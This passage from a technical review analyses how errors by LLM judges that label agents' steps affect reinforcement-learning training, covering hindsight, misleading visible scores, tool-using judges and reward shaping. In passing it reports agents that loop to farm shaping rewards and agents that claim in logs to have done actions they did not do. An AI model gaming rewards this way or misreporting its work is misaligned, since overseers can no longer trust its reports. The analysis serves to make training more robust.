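The results for the success question show that this can happen, since Jev's scores hardly varied within an attempt. Asking about the action's contribution clearly reduces the problem. The wording also helps, because it includes instructions that later failure does not erase useful progress and that later success does not make a detour useful. Those two instructions may account for as much of the improvement as the change of question, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

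The evidence is weaker for steps whose value depends on luck. Opening a likely drawer and finding it empty achieves no subgoal but reveals something new, so it counts as an "other" action and is excluded from the comparison that produced the 0.36 gap. A judge could do well on that comparison and still mark down every sensible search that found nothing. The 0.41 and 0.59 averages do not rule this out, because they come only from successful runs. Researchers could test it directly by having the agent continue from the same opening steps to a success and to a failure, then comparing the judge's scores for the shared steps.

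How much hindsight to allow also depends on what the label is supposed to mean. Fan and colleagues give their judges the entire attempt but tell them to avoid hindsight. Yet they say judges struggle with neutral steps partly because a step's usefulness often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent does or does not use a page it found. A judge that follows the instruction has to ignore that later information, even though it is the best evidence if the label is supposed to mean that the step helped.

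### What looks like progress

A judge can also learn to prefer whatever looks good at the moment. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (Liu, Che and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Freeciv, an open-source game in which players build empires over many turns. The game displays a running score based on things like citizens, technologies and wonders. A player who invests in growth may have a low score at first but finish with a high one.

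The researchers saved positions from many games and had the game's built-in computer players finish the game from each position eight times. They measured how good position $s$ was by $Y(s)$, the average final score over those replays. For positions from a language-model agent's own games, they used the final score of that game. They paired positions from different games that were at most ten turns apart. For replayed positions, the two averages had to differ by more than twice their combined standard error, so that chance was unlikely to explain which position did better.

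A pair is a *trap* when the position with the higher current score has the worse outcome:

$$\text{score}(s^+) > \text{score}(s^-) \quad \text{but} \quad Y(s^+) < Y(s^-)$$

In 40 recorded games under the default rules, 26% of such pairs were traps. The share fell from 55% in the first tenth of a game to 8% in the last tenth.

In a trap, the better position has the lower current score, so a rule that always picks the higher score gets every trap wrong and every other pair right. Five commercial language models behaved rather like this rule, picking the better position in 26% to 34% of the traps and 79% to 82% of the other pairs. If a quarter of pairs are traps, as in the recorded games, the best of these models would be right about 69% of the time, compared with 74% for the rule. Warning the models that the visible score can mislead raised their accuracy on traps only to between 32% and 38%.

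To test whether training passes this weakness on, the researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same 3,592 pairs, one with the replay outcomes and the other with GPT-5.6-sol's preferences. Those preferences matched the outcomes on 67.8% of the pairs and on 48.9% of the traps among them.

| Accuracy on pairs from new games | Traps | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, the labeller | 33.0% | 80.2% |
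| Small model trained on GPT-5.6-sol's preferences | 39.1% | 76.3% |
| Small model trained on replay outcomes | 61.0% | 85.9% |

The model that learned from preferences scored close to its labeller on traps, still below the 50% that guessing would achieve. The other model, trained on the same pairs with better labels, got most traps right. Each version was trained only once and the margins of error are wide, but the gap was just as large when the researchers compared each model at its best point in training. A version trained on 10,800 pairs reached 77.5% accuracy on traps.

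The training format also mattered. The researchers trained a similar model to predict the final score of a single position. On the traps where they could compare the two models, this model was right 52% of the time, against 69% for the judge that compared positions. It had largely memorised its training positions, and its predictions for new ones correlated only weakly with the outcomes. Step rewards need a score for each step rather than a preference between two, so the researchers compared each new position with several whose outcomes they knew.

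The Freeciv judges compared positions in a game, so the percentages do not transfer to judging a search or a command. But the mistakes are similar, because in each case the wrong option resembled the goal more closely than the correct one did. Jev preferred the drawer because the task mentioned it, and the judges that Li and colleagues tested preferred a copy command that looked right but did not work with that tool.

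The result is also a warning for anyone who trains a cheap judge on an expensive judge's labels. More labels from the expensive judge will not remove an error it makes consistently. Replays can remove it, but they have the same limits as repeated continuations. The environment has to allow rewinding, and the labels depend on who continues the game, here usually the built-in computer players.

### What the record leaves out

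Some errors are unavoidable because the record given to the judge lacks the information needed to label the step correctly. When Mohammadi's judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it could not detect faults that left the reply unchanged.

Judges can get some of the missing facts if they have access to the environment. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reported 9 August 2025 as the release date of a technical report. A judge that could only read the answer had no way to check the date, but one with a web browser opened the report's page and found that the right date was 19 September.

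Their test set has 516 attempts at 155 tasks, which involve searching the web, changing files and databases, and editing office documents. For all but the search tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to restore the environment's final state, then let the judge inspect it. The labels record whether the whole attempt succeeded or, for searches, whether each item in the answer was right, but they do not cover individual steps.

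Two models judged the attempts both with and without tools. With tools, GPT-5-mini's average F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.64 to 0.77. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.75 without tools, so Shi and colleagues' conclusion that judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them holds for DeepSeek but not for GPT-5-mini.

A lenient judge can also get a misleadingly high F1. The published error rates imply that 58 of the 129 attempts at file tasks succeeded, so a judge that approved all of them would have an F1 of 0.62, slightly above DeepSeek's 0.60 without tools. The two error rates, and the discrimination index $J$ calculated from them, show more clearly what tools changed for DeepSeek.

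| Task | Failures approved, without / with tools | Successes rejected, without / with tools | $J$, without / with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 50% / 49% | 30% / 9% | 0.20 / 0.42 |
| Databases | 70% / 57% | 11% / 6% | 0.19 / 0.37 |
| Searches that need several linked facts | 21% / 36% | 49% / 17% | 0.30 / 0.47 |
| Presentations | 11% / 11% | 54% / 21% | 0.35 / 0.68 |
| Text documents | 39% / 28% | 25% / 17% | 0.36 / 0.56 |
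| Spreadsheets | 33% / 19% | 28% / 21% | 0.39 / 0.60 |

The judge got better at telling success from failure in every row, but often by recognising more successes rather than catching more failures. On the file tasks, it still approved about half of the failed attempts. On the searches, it approved more failed attempts when it had tools than when it didn't. The office results come from only 24 to 42 attempts per type.

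Tools do not help every judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on the file tasks fell from 0.70 to 0.63 when it could use tools. GPT-5-mini also did worse with tools on one kind of search when the researchers ran it in a different agent program that made it write out its reasoning before each action.

Judging steps by checking the environment would be harder than judging outcomes that way. The final state shows whether a file is in the right folder, but not whether it was already there before a given step. A judge would need the environment restored to its state before and after each step, and would have to run its checks many times per attempt. The gains on whole attempts therefore show that access to the environment helps, but not how much it would improve step labels.

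### Errors with the evidence in view

When a judge with tools made an error, it had usually found useful evidence but misinterpreted it. Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek's errors by cause. In every group of tasks, roughly three quarters or more came from misreading a tool's output or reasoning badly about correct evidence. The rest came from failing to use a tool or using the wrong one.

In one case, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge compared the files, found the remaining copies and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but then decided that the agent's reading was defensible and approved the attempt.

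More reasoning did not reliably prevent such errors. GPT-5-mini with tools scored 0.72 at its low reasoning setting, 0.76 at medium and 0.74 at high. DeepSeek scored 0.77 whether reasoning was on or off.

Fan and colleagues describe five common kinds of error among judges that label steps from the record alone. Three of these lead judges to approve bad steps, which fits the leniency the same study measured. Judges overlook small factual mistakes and broken rules, especially in long texts. They miss flaws in the agent's reasoning, such as repeating a failed action without changing anything. They also miss faulty tool calls, including malformed ones and calls to the wrong tool.

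In the fourth kind, which they call overthinking, the judge reads too much into a rule or invents a requirement, then rejects a correct step. The fifth arises because the line between useful, neutral and wasteful exploration is unclear. Fan and colleagues do not say how common each kind is. They try to prevent some overthinking by telling judges that certain habits are acceptable, such as calling a tool without first explaining why.

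A stricter prompt would probably reduce the first three kinds of error but increase overthinking. Training on human labels can in principle reduce all four. In a small experiment, Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train a judge on 800 of their labelled attempts, and its step accuracy on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. But the benchmark contains five attempts at each task, so unless the researchers kept all five in the same set, the judge had trained on other attempts at most of the test tasks. The gain on unfamiliar tasks could be much smaller.

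Judges with tools can also be swayed by an opinion. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), the judges could run code, query databases and inspect the agent's workspace. They still reversed about one in ten of their correct verdicts after a remark from someone who thought the agent might not have finished but admitted to having only skimmed the attempt. Judges that investigated more often also changed their verdicts more, and simple countermeasures did not reliably solve the problem.

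The records that judges read are full of agents' opinions about their own work. An agent may write that it has washed a knife when nothing happened. Liu, Zhu and colleagues kept such claims from their judges by removing the agent's reasoning and showing only the commands and the environment's responses. In tasks such as answering a customer, however, the agent's words are part of the action and can't be removed.

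## How wrong labels change the training update

Training moves an agent's policy in the average direction set by many thousands of labels, so one wrong label rarely matters. Random errors mostly slow learning down. But if the errors favour a particular kind of bad step, more training makes the agent take that step more often.

### When errors depend only on whether the step is good

Let $y$ be 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, and let $\ell$ be the judge's label, also 1 or 0. As before, the judge passes a share $a$ of the good steps and a share $b$ of the bad ones (its false positive rate), and $J = a - b$. Good steps get an average label of $a$, which equals $b + J$, and bad steps get an average label of $b$. One formula covers both cases:

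$$E[\ell \mid y] = b + J\,y$$

The $E$ stands for an average over many steps. If a share $g$ of all steps is good, the average label over all steps is $b + Jg$. Training methods such as GRPO subtract this average:

$$(b + J\,y) - (b + J\,g) = J\,(y - g)$$

With a perfect judge, the result would be $y - g$. The judge's errors multiply this true signal by $J$, and the false positive rate cancels out.

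If a judge passes 90% of good steps and 40% of bad ones, and half of all steps are good, the average label is 0.65. Subtracting that average leaves good steps at +0.25 on average and bad steps at −0.25. Correct labels would have given +0.5 and −0.5, so the judge's errors halve the average signal but keep its sign, as its $J$ of 0.5 implies.

If $J$ is zero, good and bad steps get the same average label and the judge contributes only noise. If $J$ is negative, good steps get below-average labels and training discourages them. A consistently negative $J$ would be easy to fix by swapping the judge's answers.

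These effects hold only on average. The judge in the example still passes a given bad step 40% of the time, and each of those labels pushes the policy the wrong way. After 25 labels on each kind of step, the average label will typically be within about 0.10 of its long-run average for bad steps and within 0.06 for good steps. Both errors are small compared with the gap of 0.5 between the two averages, so the difference is clear. A judge that passes 55% of good steps and 45% of bad ones has a gap of only 0.1, about the size of the noise after 25 labels. Because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, this judge needs about 25 times as many to make the difference equally clear.

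### What a positive J guarantees

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does to a model over a whole training run with GRPO. They consider whole answers to a question, each good or bad, with a yes/no reward that is sometimes wrong. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma$, so the average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad ones by

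$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the share of answers that the judge passes. If $p$ is the share of the model's answers that are bad, then $p$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive as long as the model gives some good and some bad answers, so the sign of $J$ alone decides the direction. With a positive $J$, bad answers die out. With a negative one, they take over. At zero, nothing changes on average. Errors that leave $J$ positive affect how long training takes but not where it ends, and with a $J$ of 0.5 it takes roughly twice as long. Rad and colleagues also found the boundary at zero when they corrupted the rewards of a real model.

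Two judges with the same $J$ can train a model at different speeds. Suppose a strict judge passes 30% of good answers and no bad ones, while a lenient judge passes every good answer and 70% of bad ones. Both have a $J$ of 0.3. When only 10% of answers are good, the formula gives an advantage gap of 1.76 for the strict judge and 0.68 for the lenient one. These figures assume very large groups. In groups of eight, the strict judge often rejects all eight answers, which leaves no training signal, and the gaps are about 0.76 for the strict judge and 0.60 for the lenient one.

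When 90% of answers are good, the ranking of the two judges reverses. Rad and colleagues' results for late training are consistent with this. The share of bad answers eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the judge never rejects a good answer, but only in proportion to $1/t$ if it sometimes does. False positives therefore do more harm when the policy is weak, and false negatives do more harm when it is strong.

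The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is good, not on what kind of good or bad answer it is.
- The updates are small and use fresh attempts by the current model.
- The model already gives a good answer sometimes. If $p$ is exactly 1, the rate of change is zero and training never starts.
- There is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. GRPO usually includes one, and training then settles where the penalty balances the reward. A weaker judge leaves that point closer to the starting model, so its errors do affect the final result.

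The theorem treats an answer as a single choice, but each step an agent takes changes the choices it faces next, and attempts differ in length. For agents, $J(y-g)$ still describes the average label on a step, but it does not guarantee that the agent will end up with the best policy.

### Adding a judge's score to the outcome

In practice, developers often keep the outcome reward and use the judge only to adjust it. In *TRIAGE*, the adjustment to a step's advantage is $\lambda c$, where $c$ is the bonus or penalty for the step's role and $\lambda$ is the weight. Whether this helps depends on the credit that the outcome missed:

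$$\delta = A^* - A$$

Here $A$ is the advantage from the outcome and $A^*$ is the advantage the step should have received. The failed wash in the successful attempt A received +1. If it should have received 0, then $\delta$ is −1.

Without the judge, the error in a step's advantage is $\delta$, and its average square is $E[\delta^2]$. With the judge, the average square becomes

$$E[(\lambda c - \delta)^2] = E[\delta^2] + \lambda^2 E[c^2] - 2\lambda E[c\,\delta]$$

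The correction therefore reduces the error when

$$\lambda^2 E[c^2] < 2\lambda E[c\,\delta]$$

The left side is the penalty for making any correction, and it grows with the square of the weight. The right side is the benefit, which is positive only if the corrections tend to have the same sign as the missing credit. Otherwise, no positive weight helps. When the benefit is positive, the best weight is $E[c\,\delta]/E[c^2]$, and the net benefit falls to zero at twice that weight.

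*TRIAGE* writes the covariance of $c$ and $\delta$ where its proof uses the average of their product, $E[c\,\delta]$. The two are equal when the means of $c$ and $\delta$ are zero, but the means need not be zero here. The method's fixed bonuses and penalties average about +0.16 when applied to the 135 steps that people labelled.

A simple example shows how good the judge has to be. Suppose the missing credit is +0.5 for half the steps and −0.5 for the other half. The judge answers +1 or −1 and gets the sign right with probability $q$ (a different $q$ from the one above). Then $E[c^2] = 1$ and

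$$E[c\,\delta] = 0.5\,q - 0.5\,(1-q) = 0.5\,(2q-1)$$

so the squared error changes by

$$\lambda^2 - \lambda\,(2q-1)$$

The squared error is 0.25 without a judge. Adding a judge with accuracy $q$ and weight $\lambda$ leaves it unchanged when $2q - 1 = \lambda$, which means 60% accuracy at a weight of 0.2 and 70% at a weight of 0.4. The table shows the squared error with a judge.

| Judge's accuracy | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.4 |
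|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

A poor judge does more harm as the weight increases. Both kinds of error are equally likely here, so $2q - 1$ equals the judge's $J$, and the weight in this example should stay below $J$.

These thresholds apply only to this example. If the missing credit were ±0.25 instead of ±0.5, the judge would need 70% accuracy at a weight of 0.2 and 90% at 0.4, because there would be less to correct. The threshold for a real agent is unknown because $A^*$ is unknown. *TRIAGE* chose its weights based on success on training tasks, using 0.4 for the search task and 0.2 for the household game and the web shop.

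A small weight also offers less protection when every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails. The outcome advantage is then zero for all of them, so only the judge's correction distinguishes their steps. On the hardest tasks, where all attempts fail, the agent therefore learns only from the judge's correction.

A smaller squared error doesn't guarantee a better policy either. *TRIAGE* tries to connect the two using a standard result that adding certain quantities to the advantage doesn't change the average direction of training. But that result only holds for quantities that don't depend on the action, and a label that judges the action does depend on it. The correction changes the direction of training, as intended, but wrong labels can change it for the worse.

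### Errors tied to one kind of step

Suppose a judge passes 90% of good steps, every attempt to wash a knife that the agent isn't holding, and 10% of all other bad steps. If these failed washes make up 10% of bad steps, the judge passes 19% of bad steps overall. Its $J$ is 0.90 − 0.19 = 0.71, which looks excellent.

But a failed wash gets a label of 1 every time, while good steps average only 0.9. Training on these labels makes the failed wash more common, and more labels only make this effect more consistent. As a result, the judge's $J$ falls even though the judge has not changed.

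| Failed washes as a share of bad steps | Bad steps the judge passes | $J$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.35 |
| 90% | 91% | −0.01 |

Measuring $J$ once, before training, would miss this. It is more useful to check whether any common kind of bad step gets a better average label than the good steps it competes with.

Real judges make errors of this sort. In the small audit in *TRIAGE*, the judge without reasoning had an F1 of 81% at finding regressions in failed attempts but did badly in successful ones. The gap was even wider for a model with 14 billion parameters, whose F1 was 80% in failed attempts and 6% in successful ones. Missed regressions do the most harm in successful attempts, because the outcome rewards the bad step and only the judge can correct that, whereas in a failed attempt the outcome already discourages the step.

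Even perfect labels leave some error if each label carries a fixed penalty. Suppose every repeated look into an empty drawer should get an advantage of −0.5. In a successful attempt it gets +1, so a penalty moves it closer to the right value. In a failed attempt it gets −1, which is already too low, and the same penalty lowers it further. *TRIAGE* proves that the best single correction for a class of steps is the class's average missing credit, which is a compromise between such cases.

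### Scores that hardly vary

A judge can also be useless without pushing in any wrong direction. If it gives every attempt in a group the same bonus $k$, the group's average also rises by $k$, and nothing is left after GRPO subtracts the average:

$$(r_i + k) - (\text{mean}(r) + k) = r_i - \text{mean}(r)$$

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, ran into a version of this problem. They trained one model to write reasoning for a second, fixed model, which used it to write programs or solve mathematics problems. Half of the reward was for the second model's success. The other half was a judge's score for the reasoning, $k$, multiplied by how much the reasoning raised the second model's chance of success. If that chance is $P$ with the reasoning and $P_0$ without it, the average reward is

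$$\tfrac{1}{2}P + \tfrac{1}{2}k\,(P - P_0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+k)\,P - \tfrac{1}{2}k\,P_0$$

$P_0$ is fixed for a given problem, so if $k$ is also the same for every piece of reasoning in the group, the reward ranks them exactly as $P$ alone would. This result, the constant-score lemma, means that a judge that always gives the same score adds no information about quality, however high the score.

A general-purpose Qwen model with 7 billion parameters came close to this extreme. It gave the top score to 573 of 600 pieces of reasoning, and training with it worked no better on programming tasks than rewarding success alone.

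Nearly constant scores can harm training if the method normalises them separately from the outcome reward. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98 into +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. A difference of 0.01, which may be noise, then counts as much as the difference between success and failure.

A more accurate judge therefore does not always train a better model. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on open-ended medical and scientific questions, so its evidence concerns whole answers rather than agents' steps. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, using either true-or-false labels or ratings from 0 to 10. The researchers used these rewards to train two small models with GRPO, with eight answers per question. A stronger language model then graded the trained models.

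Training with ratings produced a better model than training with true/false answers in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger of the two judges, ratings did better in 7 of 8, even though they agreed less often than its true/false answers with the majority verdict of three larger models. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings, which probably explains why they helped. The reward can't distinguish between tied answers. If six of eight answers score 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0, then 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied.

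The evidence for ratings is weak, though. Ten wins out of 16 could easily be luck, many of the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and ratings lost 5 of the 8 comparisons that used the weaker judge.

Ties don't explain all of the study's results either. Asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation produced the best trained model in 12 of 16 comparisons, though it didn't consistently reduce ties. That order also gave the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings. Zhang and colleagues' results therefore support checking how much a judge's scores vary within a group, in addition to checking whether they are right.

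### Rewards for changes in a state's score

Adding step rewards from a judge that is often wrong leaves the best policy unchanged if each reward is the judge's score for the situation after the step minus its score for the situation before it. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved this.

The theorem concerns tasks in which the next situation, or *state*, depends only on the current state and the action. Let $\Phi$ be any function that gives each state a number, called its *potential*. For a step from state $s$ to state $s'$, add to the ordinary reward

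$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. Then every policy that is best with the added reward is also best without it, and vice versa.

Klassen (2016) sets out the conditions in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The number of states must be finite. If $\gamma$ is 1, so that later rewards count as much as immediate ones, every attempt must eventually reach an end state that has zero potential and gives no further reward. Müller and Kudenko (2025) add in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the potential must also be zero when a step limit ends an attempt early.

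The reason is easiest to see when $\gamma$ is 1. Over an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the added rewards are

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. The final potential is zero, so the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent did. Attempts that start from the same state therefore all gain or lose the same amount.

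Suppose a judge scores the start of the knife task at 0.3, holding the dirty knife at 0.5, and holding the clean knife at 0.7. It also makes a bad mistake by scoring a dirty knife in the drawer at 0.9.

| | Take knife, wash it, put it away | Take knife, put it away dirty, look around, stop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 |
| Rewards for differences | 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.3 | 0.2 + 0.4 + 0 − 0.9 = −0.3 |
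| Total with differences | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Plain bonus equal to the new state's score | 0.5 + 0.7 + 0 = 1.2 | 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0 = 2.3 |
| Total with plain bonus | 2.2 | 2.3 |

Using differences cancels the judge's mistake, so the successful attempt keeps its full lead of 1. With a plain bonus, the failed attempt gets the higher total, and each further look around would add another 0.9. The condition about the end also matters, because if the failed attempt had kept its last score of 0.9 when it stopped, its total would have been 0.6, almost as much as the successful one's.

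Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may change the best policy unless one knows more about the task. Usually the failure is that the agent repeats a loop of actions to keep collecting the reward. In a 1998 experiment that Klassen describes, researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the added rewards must sum to zero around any loop, which differences of potentials always do. A household agent with a plain bonus for picking up the knife could earn it repeatedly by putting the knife down and picking it up again, even if all the judge's labels were correct.

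The theorem doesn't cover how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning methods, adding these rewards is the same as starting with different estimates of how valuable each action is. Wrong potentials are thus like wrong starting estimates, which experience can correct, though it may take a long time. Even ideal potentials don't ensure fast learning. Müller and Kudenko gave a simple learner perfect potentials on a 25-by-25 grid, and it still failed to settle on a good route within 100,000 steps when its initial estimates were badly chosen.

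Many step rewards for language-model agents look like differences of potentials, but the theorem doesn't cover them because it requires that each step is also credited with the rewards that come after it. In the table, putting the knife away dirty gets +0.4 immediately and −0.9 later, a total of −0.5. Washing it gets +0.2 and then −0.7, also −0.5, so the judge's rewards favour neither action and the outcome determines which is favoured. If each step gets only its own reward, putting the knife away dirty gets +0.4 and washing it gets +0.2, so the judge's error remains. *TRIAGE* tested a comparison method of this kind, which adds the change in a learned state score to the advantage of that step alone.

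Normalisation can also break the guarantee. The version of GRPO that DeepSeekMath used for step rewards subtracts the average reward from each step's reward before adding up the later rewards. This subtraction changes an attempt's total by an amount that depends on its number of steps, so it can favour shorter or longer attempts regardless of quality.

Scoring states with hindsight causes a further problem. If a judge reads the whole attempt first, its score for the state before a step depends on what the agent does next, so the score no longer cancels equally for every action. However, seeing what happened next also helps judges recognise useful steps.

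## What happens when agents are trained on judges' step labels

An agent trained on a judge's step labels can end up better or worse than one trained on outcomes alone. The clearest evidence comes from *TRIAGE*, which varied only the quality of the judge between training runs.

### One method with better and worse judges

Two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, were trained on ALFWorld, WebShop and Search-QA, with 150 GRPO updates in each run. The judge was always Qwen3-8B, and its labels added the same small bonuses and penalties to the outcome advantage. The judging setups differed in whether the judge reasoned before answering and whether it was prompted to give evidence for each label.

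| Policy | Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop | Search-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Outcomes only | 79.6% | 70.1% | 43.3% |
| 7B | Judge without reasoning | 76.8% | 65.4% | 45.0% |
| 7B | Judge with reasoning, no evidence | 83.1% | 73.5% | 46.4% |
| 7B | Judge with reasoning and evidence | 87.5% | 77.2% | 48.1% |
| 1.7B | Outcomes only | 45.2% | 37.5% | 39.4% |
| 1.7B | Judge without reasoning | 40.7% | 35.1% | 40.2% |
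| 1.7B | Judge with reasoning, no evidence | 51.8% | 49.6% | 41.1% |
| 1.7B | Judge with reasoning and evidence | 56.4% | 55.9% | 42.3% |

The ALFWorld and WebShop figures are averages over ten training runs, while each Search-QA figure comes from a single run.

The judge without reasoning lowered success in all four comparisons on ALFWorld and WebShop. Chance is an unlikely explanation, at least for the larger policy, whose drops of 2.8 and 4.7 points are about three and four times their standard errors. With reasoning and evidence, the same judge model raised success by 7 to 18 points in those comparisons. Both judges seemed to help on Search-QA, but a difference of one or two points between single runs is weak evidence.

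In the audit, the judge without reasoning was bad at finding harmful or repeated steps in successful attempts, but overlooking those steps can't explain the damage by itself. A 7B policy trained with the good judge, with the penalty for regressions set to zero, still did slightly better than one trained on outcomes alone, scoring 81.4% on ALFWorld and 73.1% on WebShop. So the poor judge must also have credited or blamed the wrong steps, perhaps by giving the exploration bonus for another look into the same fridge. The published scores don't show which wrong labels it gave.

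Removing the exploration bonus lowered performance by only 1.7 points in each of these two environments, which could be due to chance. Most of the benefit therefore came from penalising bad steps.

The judge's accuracy in an environment did not predict how much it helped there. The reasoning judge agreed with the annotators on the role of 57% of steps in WebShop and 98% in Search-QA, but training on its labels raised the 7B policy's success by 7 points in WebShop and 5 in Search-QA. The amount of bad behaviour to correct may matter more, since 48% of the audited steps in ALFWorld and 43% in WebShop were regressions.

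A small weight also limits the harm from a wrong label. In the audit, the reasoning judge labelled two correct purchases as regressions. At the normal settings, this mistake subtracts 0.1 from an advantage of about +1, so training still reinforces the purchase. With both the weight and the penalty doubled, it subtracts 0.4. Success on WebShop fell from 77.2% to 71.8% with both doubled, barely above the result of training on outcomes alone. Doubling only one gave about 75%.

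### How much of the gain requires a judge

The reasoning judge made each update take about 1.9 times as long, and a developer could instead use the extra time to run ordinary training for longer. The researchers tested that option and several other ways to give credit to individual steps, all with the 7B policy.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only, 150 updates | 79.6% | 70.1% |
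| Outcomes only, 300 updates | 83.7% | 73.4% |
| Step credit from a predictor trained on outcomes | 85.2% | 70.8% |
| GiGPO | 87.8% | 74.3% |
| Judge gives each step a progress score | 84.8% | 72.1% |
| Judge gives each step a role | 87.5% | 77.2% |

Outcome-only training with twice as many updates achieved about half of the gain from using the judge. This comparison slightly favors outcome-only training, because its 300 updates took longer than the 150 with the judge.

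GiGPO uses no judge. It finds where different attempts reached exactly the same situation, then compares the agent's actions there by how each attempt turned out. It matched the judge on ALFWorld, where the same situations come up often. It doesn't work on Search-QA, because the agent's situation includes the documents it has retrieved, which are rarely the same twice.

The predictor learns from outcomes to estimate how an attempt will end, and a step gets credit when the estimate rises. The predictor helped on ALFWorld but hardly at all on WebShop. A common mistake on WebShop is to click an option that is already selected. This barely changes the page, so the predictor gives the useful click and its repeat nearly the same value. A judge can read the log and see that the click is a repeat.

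The progress score came from the same reasoning judge with the same view of the attempt. It added 5 points on ALFWorld and 2 on WebShop, while roles added 8 and 7. Roles may have worked better because they distinguish a search that finds nothing from a wasted move, a difference that a single progress score can easily blur. The agent trained with roles also finished successful tasks in 21.9 steps instead of 24.5 on ALFWorld and 6.8 instead of 8.0 on WebShop.

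### The same judge with a different question

Liu, Zhu and colleagues used the same judge throughout, the decision model Jev, and varied what they asked it. Jev scored every step of a Qwen2.5-1.5B policy during GRPO training. The researchers subtracted the average score in the group of attempts from each step's score and added half the difference to the step's advantage. They gave Jev either the record up to the step or the whole attempt, and asked either whether the task would succeed or whether the step had helped.

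| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Record so far, "will the task succeed?" | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Record so far, "did the step help?" | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole attempt, "will the task succeed?" | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole attempt, "did the step help?" | 82.9% | 71.4% |

The last two rows differ only in the question, and changing it made a difference of 13.6 points on ALFWorld. This is expected from the same model's scores on recorded attempts, where only the question about help clearly separated useful steps from useless ones. Testing a judge on recorded attempts first would have identified the best setting with a small fraction of the compute needed for training.

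The published error margins come from three evaluations of each trained policy and don't show how much results would vary if training were repeated. In similar ALFWorld experiments by Fan, Zheng and colleagues, results had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points across training runs. With that much variation, the 13.6-point gap is probably real, but the 4-point gap between the best and second-best settings may not be.

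The comparison with outcome-only training is weaker, because Liu, Zhu and colleagues took the outcome-only results from the paper that introduced GiGPO. That paper's released code allows 50 actions per ALFWorld attempt, while Liu, Zhu and colleagues allowed 30. When Fan, Zheng and colleagues ran outcome-only training themselves with the same 1.5B model, they got 66.3% on ALFWorld and 59.1% on WebShop, so the baseline can easily vary by several points.

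Asking Jev about success after showing it the ending should add little to the outcome reward, but the policy trained this way scored 11.5 points above the borrowed baseline on WebShop. Either Jev's answers varied more usefully on WebShop than on ALFWorld, or part of the gap comes from other differences between the two sets of runs. A 7B policy trained with Jev's help also beat the borrowed baseline, by 6.2 points on ALFWorld and 7.5 on WebShop, though other differences between the runs may explain part of those gaps too.

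The agent became much better at ALFWorld than Jev, the judge that scored it, which solved only 42.9% of the same tasks when it chose the actions itself. The gap was widest on tasks that require cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. Jev solved 14.7% of these, and the best policy solved 86.8%. Training on outcomes alone can take a policy of this size well past Jev, which makes the result less surprising. But it does mean that a developer shouldn't reject a judge merely because it does badly at the task itself.

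### A decision model with three training methods

Fan, Zheng and colleagues also used Jev and a 1.5B policy, but relied on the judge more heavily. They standardised its scores across all the steps in a group before adding them to the advantage. On ALFWorld they gave the standardised scores full weight, so the judge influenced a step about as much as the outcome did. They tried this with GRPO, GiGPO and GraphGPO, which links the situations that recur across attempts into a graph.

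| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with Jev | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO with Jev | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
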